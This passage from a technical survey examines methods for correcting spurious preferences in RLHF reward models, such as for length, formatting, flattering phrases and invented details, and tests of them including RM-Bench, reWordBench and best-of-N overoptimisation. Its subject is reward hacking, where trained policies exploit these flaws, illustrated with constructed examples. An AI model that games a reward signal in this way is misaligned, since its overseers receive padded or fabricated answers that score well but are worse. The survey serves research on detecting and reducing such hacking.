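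Some of these, such as repeating the user's details, would be easy to leave off a list drawn up in advance.

### Retraining on the suspect features

As in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o inserts a suspect feature into the rejected answer of an existing pair. The method keeps a pair only if a second GPT-4o call confirms that the preferred answer is still better and lacks the feature, and that the rewritten answer has it. For RM-Mistral-7B, about a quarter of the 3,000 attempts (500 for each of six features) passed this check and a length limit, leaving 775 pairs. There were 811 and 528 pairs for the other two reward models. The researchers fine-tuned each reward model on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.

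They also fine-tuned a control on the same amount of data, all of it ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test whether superficial features mislead a model, and JudgeBench tests general judgement. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
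| FsfairX | JudgeBench | 58.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBench | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | JudgeBench | 70.7 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

Without the control, the method would look better than it is. On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone account for 60% to 70% of the improvement. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs account for most of the improvement in the two weaker reward models. For Skywork, the strongest of the three, the targeted pairs add 0.4 points or less on either benchmark, which could easily be noise.

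The results by category are puzzling because most of the six features concern style, yet in RewardHackBench's style category the targeted pairs did no better than ordinary ones for any reward model. For FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, the largest gains over the control, 6.2 points each, were in the sycophancy category. Part of the pairs' effect may have come from training the models to give more weight to substance, rather than from removing the particular preferences the explainer had named. The evaluation tested only how the reward models judge given answers, not how a policy trained on them would behave.

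### When the explanation is wrong

One of the published edits shows how an edit can seem to confirm a wrong explanation. The prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed explanation is that the reward model prefers answers that address the question before giving context. The lower-scored answer was muddled and said that cattle have wings. The editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the beginning, and the score rose by 2.7. This addition addresses the question first, but it also makes the answer more accurate. When the editor moved the same statement from the beginning of a good answer to the end, the score fell by 1.3. So order probably affects this reward model's scores, but the first edit makes the effect seem about twice as large.

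A mistaken explanation of this kind can give the reward model a new bias if it is used to build corrective pairs. The final check admits a pair only if the suspect feature is in the losing answer and not in the winning one, so in the targeted pairs the feature always predicts a loss. Suppose a reward model's scores do not depend on stated uncertainty, but the explainer wrongly reports that they do. In the ordinary half of the training data, the answers differ by 1 unit of quality and raters pick the better one 75% of the time. In the targeted half, the winner is always 1 unit better and the loser always states its uncertainty. The quadratic approximation then gives a weight of 1.0 to quality and −1.0 to stated uncertainty. Although every label in the targeted half is correct, the model now penalises an honest error range as heavily as the loss of one unit of quality.

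The risk is greatest for features that are sometimes good. Quantified uncertainty is on the list because a made-up confidence level can make an answer look careful, but when a forecast is uncertain, a correct answer includes a range. GPT-5.5 made the final classification of what counted as a bias, using explanations from pairs where the reward model's preference differed from the human label. Those labels can be wrong or reflect something else in the answer.

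Before choosing between ties and strict preferences, developers can reduce the danger by measuring the feature's effect on new answers and asking people how often they prefer the version with it. If people like the feature in some answers but not others, the training set also needs pairs in which the better answer has it.

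## Separating length and style from quality inside the reward model

Developers who can't get reliable edited pairs can keep their ordinary preference pairs and change the reward model instead. One approach is to capture length in a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the score that trains the policy. Other approaches restrict what the score can depend on, or remove style signals from the trained reward model.

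### Two heads, one of them for length

Shen and colleagues tried this in 2023 with two reward models, a small one to learn the bias and a larger one to learn the rest. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) needs only one. Instead of the usual single linear layer on top, ODIN has two, called heads, which read the same internal state. One gives a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$, and training fits their sum to the preference labels:

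$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log\sigma\big(r^Q(y_c) + r^L(y_c) - r^Q(y_r) - r^L(y_r)\big)$$

This loss doesn't determine which head learns what, so ODIN adds a second term. Let $\ell$ be the number of tokens in an answer and $\rho$ the Pearson correlation across the answers in a training batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_L = \big|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r^L, \ell)$$

The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. The four answers about bread can serve as a small batch:

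| Answer | Length | Toy reward | Quality head | Length head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Padded | 4 | 5.2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| False | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Padded and false | 4 | 4.2 | 1 | 3.2 |

The toy reward has a correlation of 0.92 with length. If each head started with half of the reward, the term would be 0.92 − 0.92 = 0. With the split in the last two columns, the term is 0 − 1 = −1. The heads still add up to the same reward, so the fit to the labels doesn't change. Once developers discard the length head, padding adds no reward and the correct answer scores 1.0 higher than the false one.

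The length head is useful when training the reward model, even though its output is never used to train the policy. If the labels favour longer answers, the reward model has to fit that preference somewhere. Without a length head, the ranking loss would keep making the quality score depend on length.

A third term, $\mathcal{L}_O = |W_Q W_L^\top|$, pushes the weight vectors of the two heads towards being orthogonal, so that the heads use different directions of the shared internal state. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both added terms, so ODIN normalises the weights to prevent this. The full loss is the sum of the three terms, and setting the strength of both added terms to 1 worked without much tuning.

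### What ODIN achieved

Chen and colleagues trained ODIN from the language model Vicuna-7B on about 22,000 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. On test pairs, a rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, although the longer answer was the preferred one in 66% of those pairs.

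They then trained many policies with different settings and compared the best ones at each average length, so that no policy could win just because a judge likes long or short answers. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's, and at 210 tokens and above, ODIN's policies did better than those trained on the ordinary reward. This was true for both PPO and a simpler algorithm, even though the ordinary-reward policies had received more tuning, including an explicit length penalty. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers at each of three matched lengths, though their guidelines asked them to value brevity.

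The accuracy results are less reassuring when broken down by which answer was longer. When the preferred answer was longer, the quality head was right 82.4% of the time, down from 86.8% for the ordinary reward model. When the preferred answer was shorter, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below chance. Since the preferred answer was longer in 66% of pairs, these figures imply that the quality head scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model.

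A score can favour the longer answer to every prompt without correlating with length, because the correlation mixes answers to different prompts. Suppose answers of length 1 and 2 to one prompt score 2.0 and 3.0, and answers of length 3 and 4 to another prompt score 1.5 and 2.5. The correlation across all four answers is zero, but the longer answer scores higher for both prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss allows this because adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the margin between any two of its answers. ODIN also computes its correlation separately for preferred and rejected answers, so the two answers in a pair never enter the same calculation. Correlating the margin in each pair with the difference in length would test the comparison that trains the policy.

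### Quality that comes with length

The obvious objection to decorrelation is that longer answers are sometimes better. In the six answers used earlier to show why a correlation can mislead, length and quality had a correlation of 0.72. A fair reward model that scored only quality would therefore incur a penalty. The quality head could avoid it with this score:

$$r^Q = \text{quality} - 0.34 \times \text{length}$$

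This has zero correlation with length in that sample. The length head can add the 0.34 back, so the sum still fits the labels and the problem doesn't show up in the ranking loss. But once the length head is removed, cutting 3 units of length raises the score by 1.03, slightly more than adding one unit of quality does. The orthogonality term doesn't prevent this, because training also changes the internal state that both heads use as input.

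Whether ODIN over-corrects for length depends on the data. The original ODIN still favoured longer answers, so it didn't over-correct on average. But in Kim and colleagues' comparison, the ODIN policy wrote the shortest answers and had the lowest raw win rate, which is consistent with over-correction.

### Making scores independent of a named feature

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) begin with a stricter goal, counterfactual invariance. A reward model is invariant to length if making an answer longer or shorter, with everything else unchanged, would not change its score. Checking this directly requires edited answers, so they instead require the scores to be statistically independent of length, which they can check on ordinary data.

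Independence demands more than zero correlation. Suppose short answers all score 2, while half of the long answers score 0 and half score 4. The averages are equal and the correlation is zero, but a policy can gain 2 by learning to write the better-scoring long answers. To detect such differences, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two whole distributions. Its square can be written as

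$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(u,u') + \mathbb{E}\,k(v,v') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v)$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are independent draws from $P$, $v$ and $v'$ are independent draws from $Q$, and $k$ measures how close two scores are. With $k(u,v) = e^{-(u-v)^2/2}$, the short and long answers in the example have a squared distance of 1.23, whereas identical distributions have a distance of zero. In training, Wang and colleagues sort answers into bins by length and add the distances between all pairs of bins to the usual loss.

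They describe independence as a necessary but not sufficient condition for invariance. For example, suppose hard questions need longer answers, so that quality equals length plus some unrelated variation. A reward of quality minus length is then independent of length, yet adding 3 units of padding lowers the reward by 3.

The same example shows that independence is not always necessary either. A reward equal to quality doesn't increase with padding, but it still rises with length because the longer answers are better. Wang and colleagues call independence necessary because they assume, in their causal diagram, that the part of an answer that length doesn't affect is also statistically independent of length. That assumption fails when a question calls for both more detail and more words.

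They also tried a conditional version, which requires independence separately among chosen answers and among rejected ones. This partly meets the objection about quality. If every winner has a quality of 2 and every loser a quality of 1, a reward for quality incurs no penalty even when winners are longer on average. A bonus for length is still penalized, because length varies within each group. But if longer winners are also better than shorter winners, the conditional version penalizes a reward for quality too.

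### What independence achieved, and what it cost

In one test, the researchers put "Yes, you are right." before the chosen answer with 80% probability and before the rejected one with 20% probability. They trained policies on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 answers per test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional version reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%.

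The measure exaggerates the improvement if most answers still contain the phrase. If every answer had the same chance of containing it, lowering that chance from 99.8% to 96.8% would be enough to cut the measure from 92.7% to 19.8%. Every prompt also included the correct answer as the user's guess, so agreeing with the user was accurate, and the experiment is more about a stock phrase than about flattery.

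Another test used reviews from Yelp, IMDb and Amazon, selected so that every positive review mentioned a certain concept, such as food. The table averages results over three concepts per site. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is the average size of the shift the concept causes in the policy's predictions, ideally zero.

| Reviews | Ordinary, accuracy | Conditional, accuracy | Unconditional, accuracy | Ordinary, bias | Conditional, bias | Unconditional, bias |
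|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 98.6% | 97.7% | 13.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| IMDb | 73.9% | 57.6% | 88.0% | 18.2 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| Amazon | 67.0% | 82.4% | 65.3% | 9.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The conditional version always had the lowest bias, but on IMDb its accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. A policy that guesses also shows little bias, so developers should read the two measures together. The unconditional version did better on demographic bias, lowering an average discrimination score from 0.121 to 0.058, while the conditional version lowered it to 0.084. Developers would therefore need to try both versions.

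Policies trained with either version scored better at a given length than those trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty. Stronger regularisation also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher.

Wang and colleagues justify using independence by arguing that a 50-word counterfactual of a 100-word answer is "very hard to create". Kim and colleagues later made length counterfactuals in bulk, and RATE's double rewriting removes some of the rewriter's side effects. Any language model can add or remove 50 words of filler. But Wang and colleagues' argument still holds for answers without filler, because halving them usually means losing content.

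### Splitting the internal state

Independence methods require developers to name the feature. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this with a model called CausalRM. It splits the reward model's internal state $h$ into two sets of numbers, $z^c$ for what should determine the reward and $z^{nc}$ for everything else. A linear head calculates the reward from $z^c$ alone. The training objective is

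$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \text{KL}(z^c) + \lambda_2 \big\lVert h - d(z^c, z^{nc})\big\rVert^2 + \lambda_3 \text{KL}(z^{nc}) - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss. Each KL term measures how far a set of numbers departs from random noise, so it penalizes storing information in that set. The squared term trains a decoder $d$ to reconstruct $h$ from both sets together, which prevents the model from simply discarding information.

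In the last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an extra head that predicts the preference label from $z^{nc}$. Training lowers this loss for the head but reverses the sign of the gradient before passing it to the rest of the model, which therefore learns to remove from $z^{nc}$ whatever predicts the label.

This is a problem because spurious features do predict the label in the training data. If longer answers tend to win, the reversed gradient pushes length out of $z^{nc}$, and the reconstruction term then encourages the model to store it in $z^c$, although the designers want it in $z^{nc}$.

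The penalty on information in $z^c$, known as an information bottleneck, also doesn't guarantee that $z^c$ keeps quality rather than length. In the earlier dataset with 75% and 70% majorities, learning the preference for quality lowers the loss on the relevant pairs from 0.69 to 0.56, while learning the preference for length lowers it to 0.61. If both preferences take the same amount of information to store, a penalty between those two reductions removes length and keeps quality. But if raters picked the longer answer 80% of the time, learning the length preference would lower the loss to 0.50, and a bottleneck would remove quality first.

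### How the split model performed

CausalRM did better in experiments than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected answers, trained reward models on the result, and then tested them with the phrase added at random. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, that answer won 94% of the time. Compared with clean training, accuracy on the main test sets fell by 1.7 points for CausalRM, 4.0 points for InfoRM, which has an information bottleneck but no second set of numbers, and 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model. The objective by itself doesn't explain why CausalRM relied so little on a feature that predicted the labels so well.

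For mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on rewards from each reward model. The table gives the trained policies' accuracy (%) on problems like those in training and on five other problem sets. GoalRM is an earlier method that trains a reward model's internal state to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

| Reward model | Similar problems | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 66.9 | 80.0 |
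| Ordinary | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| InfoRM | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| GoalRM | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| CausalRM | 74.0 | 89.6 |

InfoRM's scores kept rising during training while the policy's accuracy fell sharply, so an information bottleneck alone can make reward hacking worse. CausalRM clearly beat the ordinary reward model but beat GoalRM by only 1.1 to 1.5 points.

The most direct evidence on length is a plot of the average reward for chosen mathematics answers, binned by length. For CausalRM, the averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while the other reward models gave noticeably lower scores to longer answers. Using only chosen answers holds quality roughly constant, but the standard deviation would also be low if CausalRM's scores were on a smaller scale. The test also compares answers to different problems, so it doesn't show what happens when someone pads one solution. Because the other models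 preferred short answers here, the plot provides little evidence about a preference for long ones.

### Rewarding answers that reveal the question

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) strengthens a feature that should affect the reward, namely whether an answer addresses its prompt. Its method, CARP, trains a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. The decoder trains on 20,000 prompts with four answers each. Answers to the same prompt share its subject but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to use the subject and ignore the style.

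The reconstruction error $s$ is low when an answer makes its prompt easy to recover. CARP adds it to the margin during reward model training:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_c - r_r + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

The labels still determine the total inside the brackets. If that total ends up equal to the ordinary margin, the learned reward is the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error, so it favours answers that stay on the subject. For example, if the ordinary margin would be 1.0 and $k(s_c - s_r)$ is −0.5 because the chosen answer fits the prompt better, the reward margin has to grow to 1.5 for the total to reach 1.0.

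The decoder distinguished human-preferred answers from longer or more flattering rewrites in 87.7% of 300 cases. When trained on only one answer per prompt, it scored 79.3%, or 83.3% with four times as many prompts. It picked the chosen answer over the rejected one 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the error adds information independent of the labels. It also means the decoder can't help with correctness, since the false answer about carbon monoxide identifies its question just as well as the true one.

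They then trained reward models on 70,000 preference pairs. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent for models built on Gemma-2-9b-it, alongside a version of RRM retrained on the same data. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of pairs in each category.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
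| RRM | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 85.9 |
| CARP | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 |

With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored 75.5% overall and CARP scored 74.5%. CARP loses accuracy on safety because it switches off its correction when the chosen answer fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one, and a refusal can look off-topic. RRM, which also rewards relevance, loses far more there.

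To test for length bias, the team lengthened each preferred answer and then shortened the result. The ordinary reward model scored 24.6% on these pairs, which presumably means it chose the longer version about three times in four. CARP scored 48.0%, close to the 50% expected if length didn't matter. It was also better at preferring a long answer that stayed on topic to one that drifted (64.2% against 50.0%). The practical gain was small when the models were used to select the best of eight answers. The length-controlled win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, the raw win rate didn't change, and answers became 3% shorter.

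This method might even favour padding that repeats the prompt. The padded answer about bread repeats "why bread dough rises" at both ends, which should make the prompt easier to recover. RewardExplainer had already found a reward model that seemed to favour answers repeating details from the user's question. The reconstruction error had almost no correlation with length across a sample of answers, but that doesn't rule out a bonus for repeating the prompt.

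### Removing style features from a finished reward model

All these methods require training. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the internal state of an already trained reward model while it scores an answer. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as the presence of bold markers. Public autoencoders are available for some language models, so for those models this step needs no new training either.

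To find the features for formatting, GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, each with a plain-text copy that removed only the markup. This is one of the few edits that software can check almost completely. For each feature $j$, the researchers measured how much more active it was in the Markdown version, and calculated

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar\mu_j$ is the average difference and $\bar\sigma_j$ its variability across pairs, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A high score means that the feature responds to formatting strongly and consistently. They set the ten highest-scoring features to zero, converted the result back to an internal state and let the reward model continue from there. Most of the leading candidates were in its first few layers.

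The table shows averages across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. In RM-Bench, the correct answer has the fancier style in Easy pairs and the plainer style in Hard pairs.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 69.9 |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 51.5 |

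Removing the features cut the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs from 42 points to about 30. Accuracy on Normal pairs, where style can't help, fell by 1 point, so the reward models became less biased but no better at judging content. A Gemma-based reward model similarly gained 5.7 points on Hard pairs and lost 4.3 on Easy ones.

The last row comes from a simpler method that subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain text from every internal state. Its collapse does not justify Sun and colleagues' conclusion that debiasing requires the autoencoder, because the method subtracts the same vector from plain answers as from formatted ones. In a linear model, this would leave every margin unchanged, so any effect must come from how later layers process unfamiliar states. A fairer comparison would remove only the component of each state along the formatting direction.

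Features also don't transfer safely between reward models. Applying features found in the Skywork reward model to a second model raised that model's accuracy on Hard pairs from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its accuracy on Easy pairs from 91.9% to 54.2% and its average accuracy by 6.5 points. The second model probably used the same features to judge whether an answer was well organised.

### Fixing individual neurons

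*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* works directly on neurons, the individual numbers inside the network. Using 500 RewardBench examples, the researchers correlated each neuron's activity with five style features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the overlap between answer and prompt. They then fixed the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations at their median values, so these neurons no longer varied between answers. This affected 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model, GRM, and 0.085% in another, FsfairX.

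The selection uses ordinary answers, not edited pairs, so a neuron that is more active for long answers may respond to thoroughness instead of word count. SteerRM's Markdown pairs avoid this problem because both versions have the same content.

The effects were small. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. The researchers also used the reward models to label training data for policies. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO on FsfairX's labels. The regression method estimates the part of the score that length predicts, then subtracts it.

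| Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Length penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| Regression on length | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| Fixed neurons | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

Fixing neurons raised both win rates slightly but hardly shortened the answers. In the labels from FsfairX, the longer answer won 63.2% of pairs before the change and 63.4% after, so the higher win rates can't come from a weaker preference for length. With GRM, the share fell from 54.9% to 51.7%.

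Length penalties and regression have much larger effects but can overcorrect. The regression raised FsfairX's accuracy on Hard pairs from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered it on Easy pairs from 88.4% to 59.6%, so the model now favoured the plainer answer. A penalty of 0.001 per character gave this reward model its best overall RM-Bench accuracy, 73.0%, up from 71.3%. That penalty is worth trying before editing neurons, since it takes one line of code.

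### When to change the model instead of the data

A penalty inside the reward model makes most sense when software can measure the feature but a rewriter can't change it without changing something else. Length in dense technical answers is a good example, and ODIN or the conditional form of independence needs only token counts to correct for it. CARP suits developers who don't know which features to worry about, provided that safety prompts are rare or handled separately.

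Steering a finished model is preferable if developers can't retrain it or want to turn the correction on and off. If they can retrain it, they should consider training on the 500 Markdown pairs instead, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* needed only slightly more pairs per feature. Training can teach a reward model that a table is good when the user asked for one, whereas setting a feature to zero removes the signal everywhere, including from the user's request.

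New data are needed when length and quality always change together in the existing pairs, because no method of separating them inside the model can determine which one the raters wanted. A few hundred short, correct answers paired with long, wrong ones would provide that information, though someone might have to write them by hand.

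## Testing the corrected reward model against an optimising policy

Whichever repair they choose, developers usually begin by counting how many answer pairs in a fixed test set the corrected reward model ranks correctly. Other models, or earlier versions of the policy, wrote those answers. A policy in training writes new answers and learns to favour those that score highest, so its answers can have faults that are rare in the test set.

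Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a defect that the reward model scores above everything else. A test set of 1,000 pairs contains about two such answers, so the fault lowers accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-16 sampling returns a defective answer for 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,024 does so for 64%.

Reward models are also least reliable on rare answers, because few training pairs cover them. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) point out in *Sail into the Headwind* that a poor answer that appears in only one comparison may win it by luck. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer worse by 1 unit of true reward still wins 27% of the time. They use an example with three possible answers to prove that one lucky win can mislead DPO and several related methods, even if the policy stays close to its starting point.

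### Five tests in order of cost

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Whether the model still fits people's labels | Any bias that the labels share |
| Pairs in which style favours the worse answer (RM-Bench) | Whether style outweighs correctness | Other features, and larger differences in style |
| Pairs after changes that keep the meaning (reWordBench) | Whether rankings depend on incidental wording or layout | A preference that the changes leave in place |
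| Best-of-N at rising N | Whether high scores go to poor answers that the starting policy sometimes writes | Answers that the starting policy almost never writes |
| Full policy training, judged by people or an independent model | What a policy learns to exploit | Faults that the judge shares or that the run did not reach |

Held-out accuracy is mainly useful for checking whether the correction has damaged the reward model. A good correction may lower accuracy slightly, as ODIN did, but a fall to near 50% means the model has lost most of its ability to tell better responses from worse ones.

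### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) aims to pair right and wrong answers that differ only slightly. In one example, a reward model gave a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66.

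The benchmark has 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 228 for code, 529 for mathematics and 441 for safety. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a version with factual errors, and people checked both. For code and mathematics, the researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and used unit tests and known solutions to pick one right and one wrong answer. For safety, the right response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming.

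GPT-4o then removed the Markdown from each detailed answer and summarised the result. With three styles each for the correct and wrong answers, every prompt gives nine comparisons, which make up the Easy, Normal and Hard groups described earlier. In chat, the correct answers average 40, 351 and 423 tokens across the three styles. The wrong detailed answers are about 16% longer than the correct ones, so even Normal accuracy in chat is slightly confounded by length.

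The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the best overall average but did worse than guessing on Hard pairs, as did 12 others in the top 20. On Hard pairs in mathematics, it was right only 28.4% of the time. Later repairs have brought modest gains. The 2026 method of Sun and colleagues reached about 54% on Hard pairs, and that of Wang and colleagues, also from 2026, reached about 57%.

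The last row shows why developers shouldn't simply aim for the highest Hard accuracy. SOLAR did better when the right answer was the plainer one, so it probably favours plain answers. A successful correction narrows the gap between Easy and Hard without lowering Normal accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether separate scores keep style and correctness apart. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in safety. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

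The evidence that RM-Bench predicts policy performance is weak. Reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench had a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of trained policies (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). Liu and colleagues call the RM-Bench correlation strong, but they tested four reward models, and they used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety and Normal accuracy for code.

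The benchmark also fixes the size of the style difference, so a policy that pads more than the test answers do may still exploit a reward model that passes. In the running example, a length weight of 0.2 was low enough for one policy but too high for another.

### reWordBench

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some changes follow a template, such as adding quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases and translation into Spanish and back. A third group is specific to particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in a program.

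One of these changes exposed a spurious feature in RewardBench. Every correct mathematics answer in the benchmark puts its result in a box, and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Among seven reward models of the usual scoring type, the one with the highest original accuracy no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

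They then trained a reward model to give an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. Their training data contain a rating $s$ for each answer instead of preference pairs, so the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$. The second term is a squared finite difference, so each paraphrase works like a tied pair. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

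| Category | Ordinary model, original pairs | Ordinary model, altered pairs | Paraphrase-trained, original pairs | Paraphrase-trained, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Accuracy on altered pairs rose by 3 to 4 points in every category except safety. In safety, the drop in accuracy from original to altered pairs shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but the new model was less accurate on both. Developers should therefore look at accuracy on altered pairs as well as the size of the drop.

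### Best-of-N at rising N

The next test gives the reward model many answers to choose from and measures the true quality of its choices. Because human judgements of thousands of answers are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a fixed "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels the preference pairs used to train a smaller proxy reward model, then scores the answers that the proxy selects. As the proxy chooses from more answers, the gold score of its choices rises at first, then levels off or falls.

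Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. From one such pool of $S$ answers, one can estimate the result for every smaller N without sampling again:

$$\hat g_N = \sum_{i=N}^{S} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{S}{N}}\; g_{(i)}$$

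where $g_{(i)}$ is the gold score of the answer with the $i$-th lowest proxy score. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of N answers in which that answer has the highest proxy score.

Their main finding is that the peak, the best gold score at any N, grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons, though $\log M$ fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. If the gain is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Real preference data may do worse, because raters have systematic biases, whereas the gold model has none when its own scores define quality.

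Best-of-N also applies limited optimisation pressure. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 8.0 for N = 8,192. Matching a trained policy with a divergence of 15 would take nearly 9 million samples per prompt. An answer that the starting policy writes once in a million attempts will appear in fewer than 1% of pools of 8,192, but training can make it common if the policy samples it.

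### A constructed example of one bias replacing another

The following example is constructed and extends the toy reward model. Suppose the model also overvalues invented details, such as a made-up study about yeast:

$$r = 1.0 \times \text{quality} + 0.8 \times \text{length} + 3.0 \times \text{invented details}$$

Developers measure the length bias, correct it completely and leave the rest unchanged. The starting policy writes four kinds of answer about bread:

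| Answer | Per 1,000 samples | Quality | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and false | 600 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Short and correct | 348 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Padded and false | 50 | 1 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Short, with an invented study | 2 | 0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

Best-of-N then gives these averages:

| N | Before: score | Before: quality | Before: padded | After: score | After: quality | After: invented study |
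|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | 1.35 | 5% | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2.94 | 1.67 | 19% | 1.83 | 1.81 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 3.60 | 1.41 | 56% | 2.03 | 1.94 | 3% |
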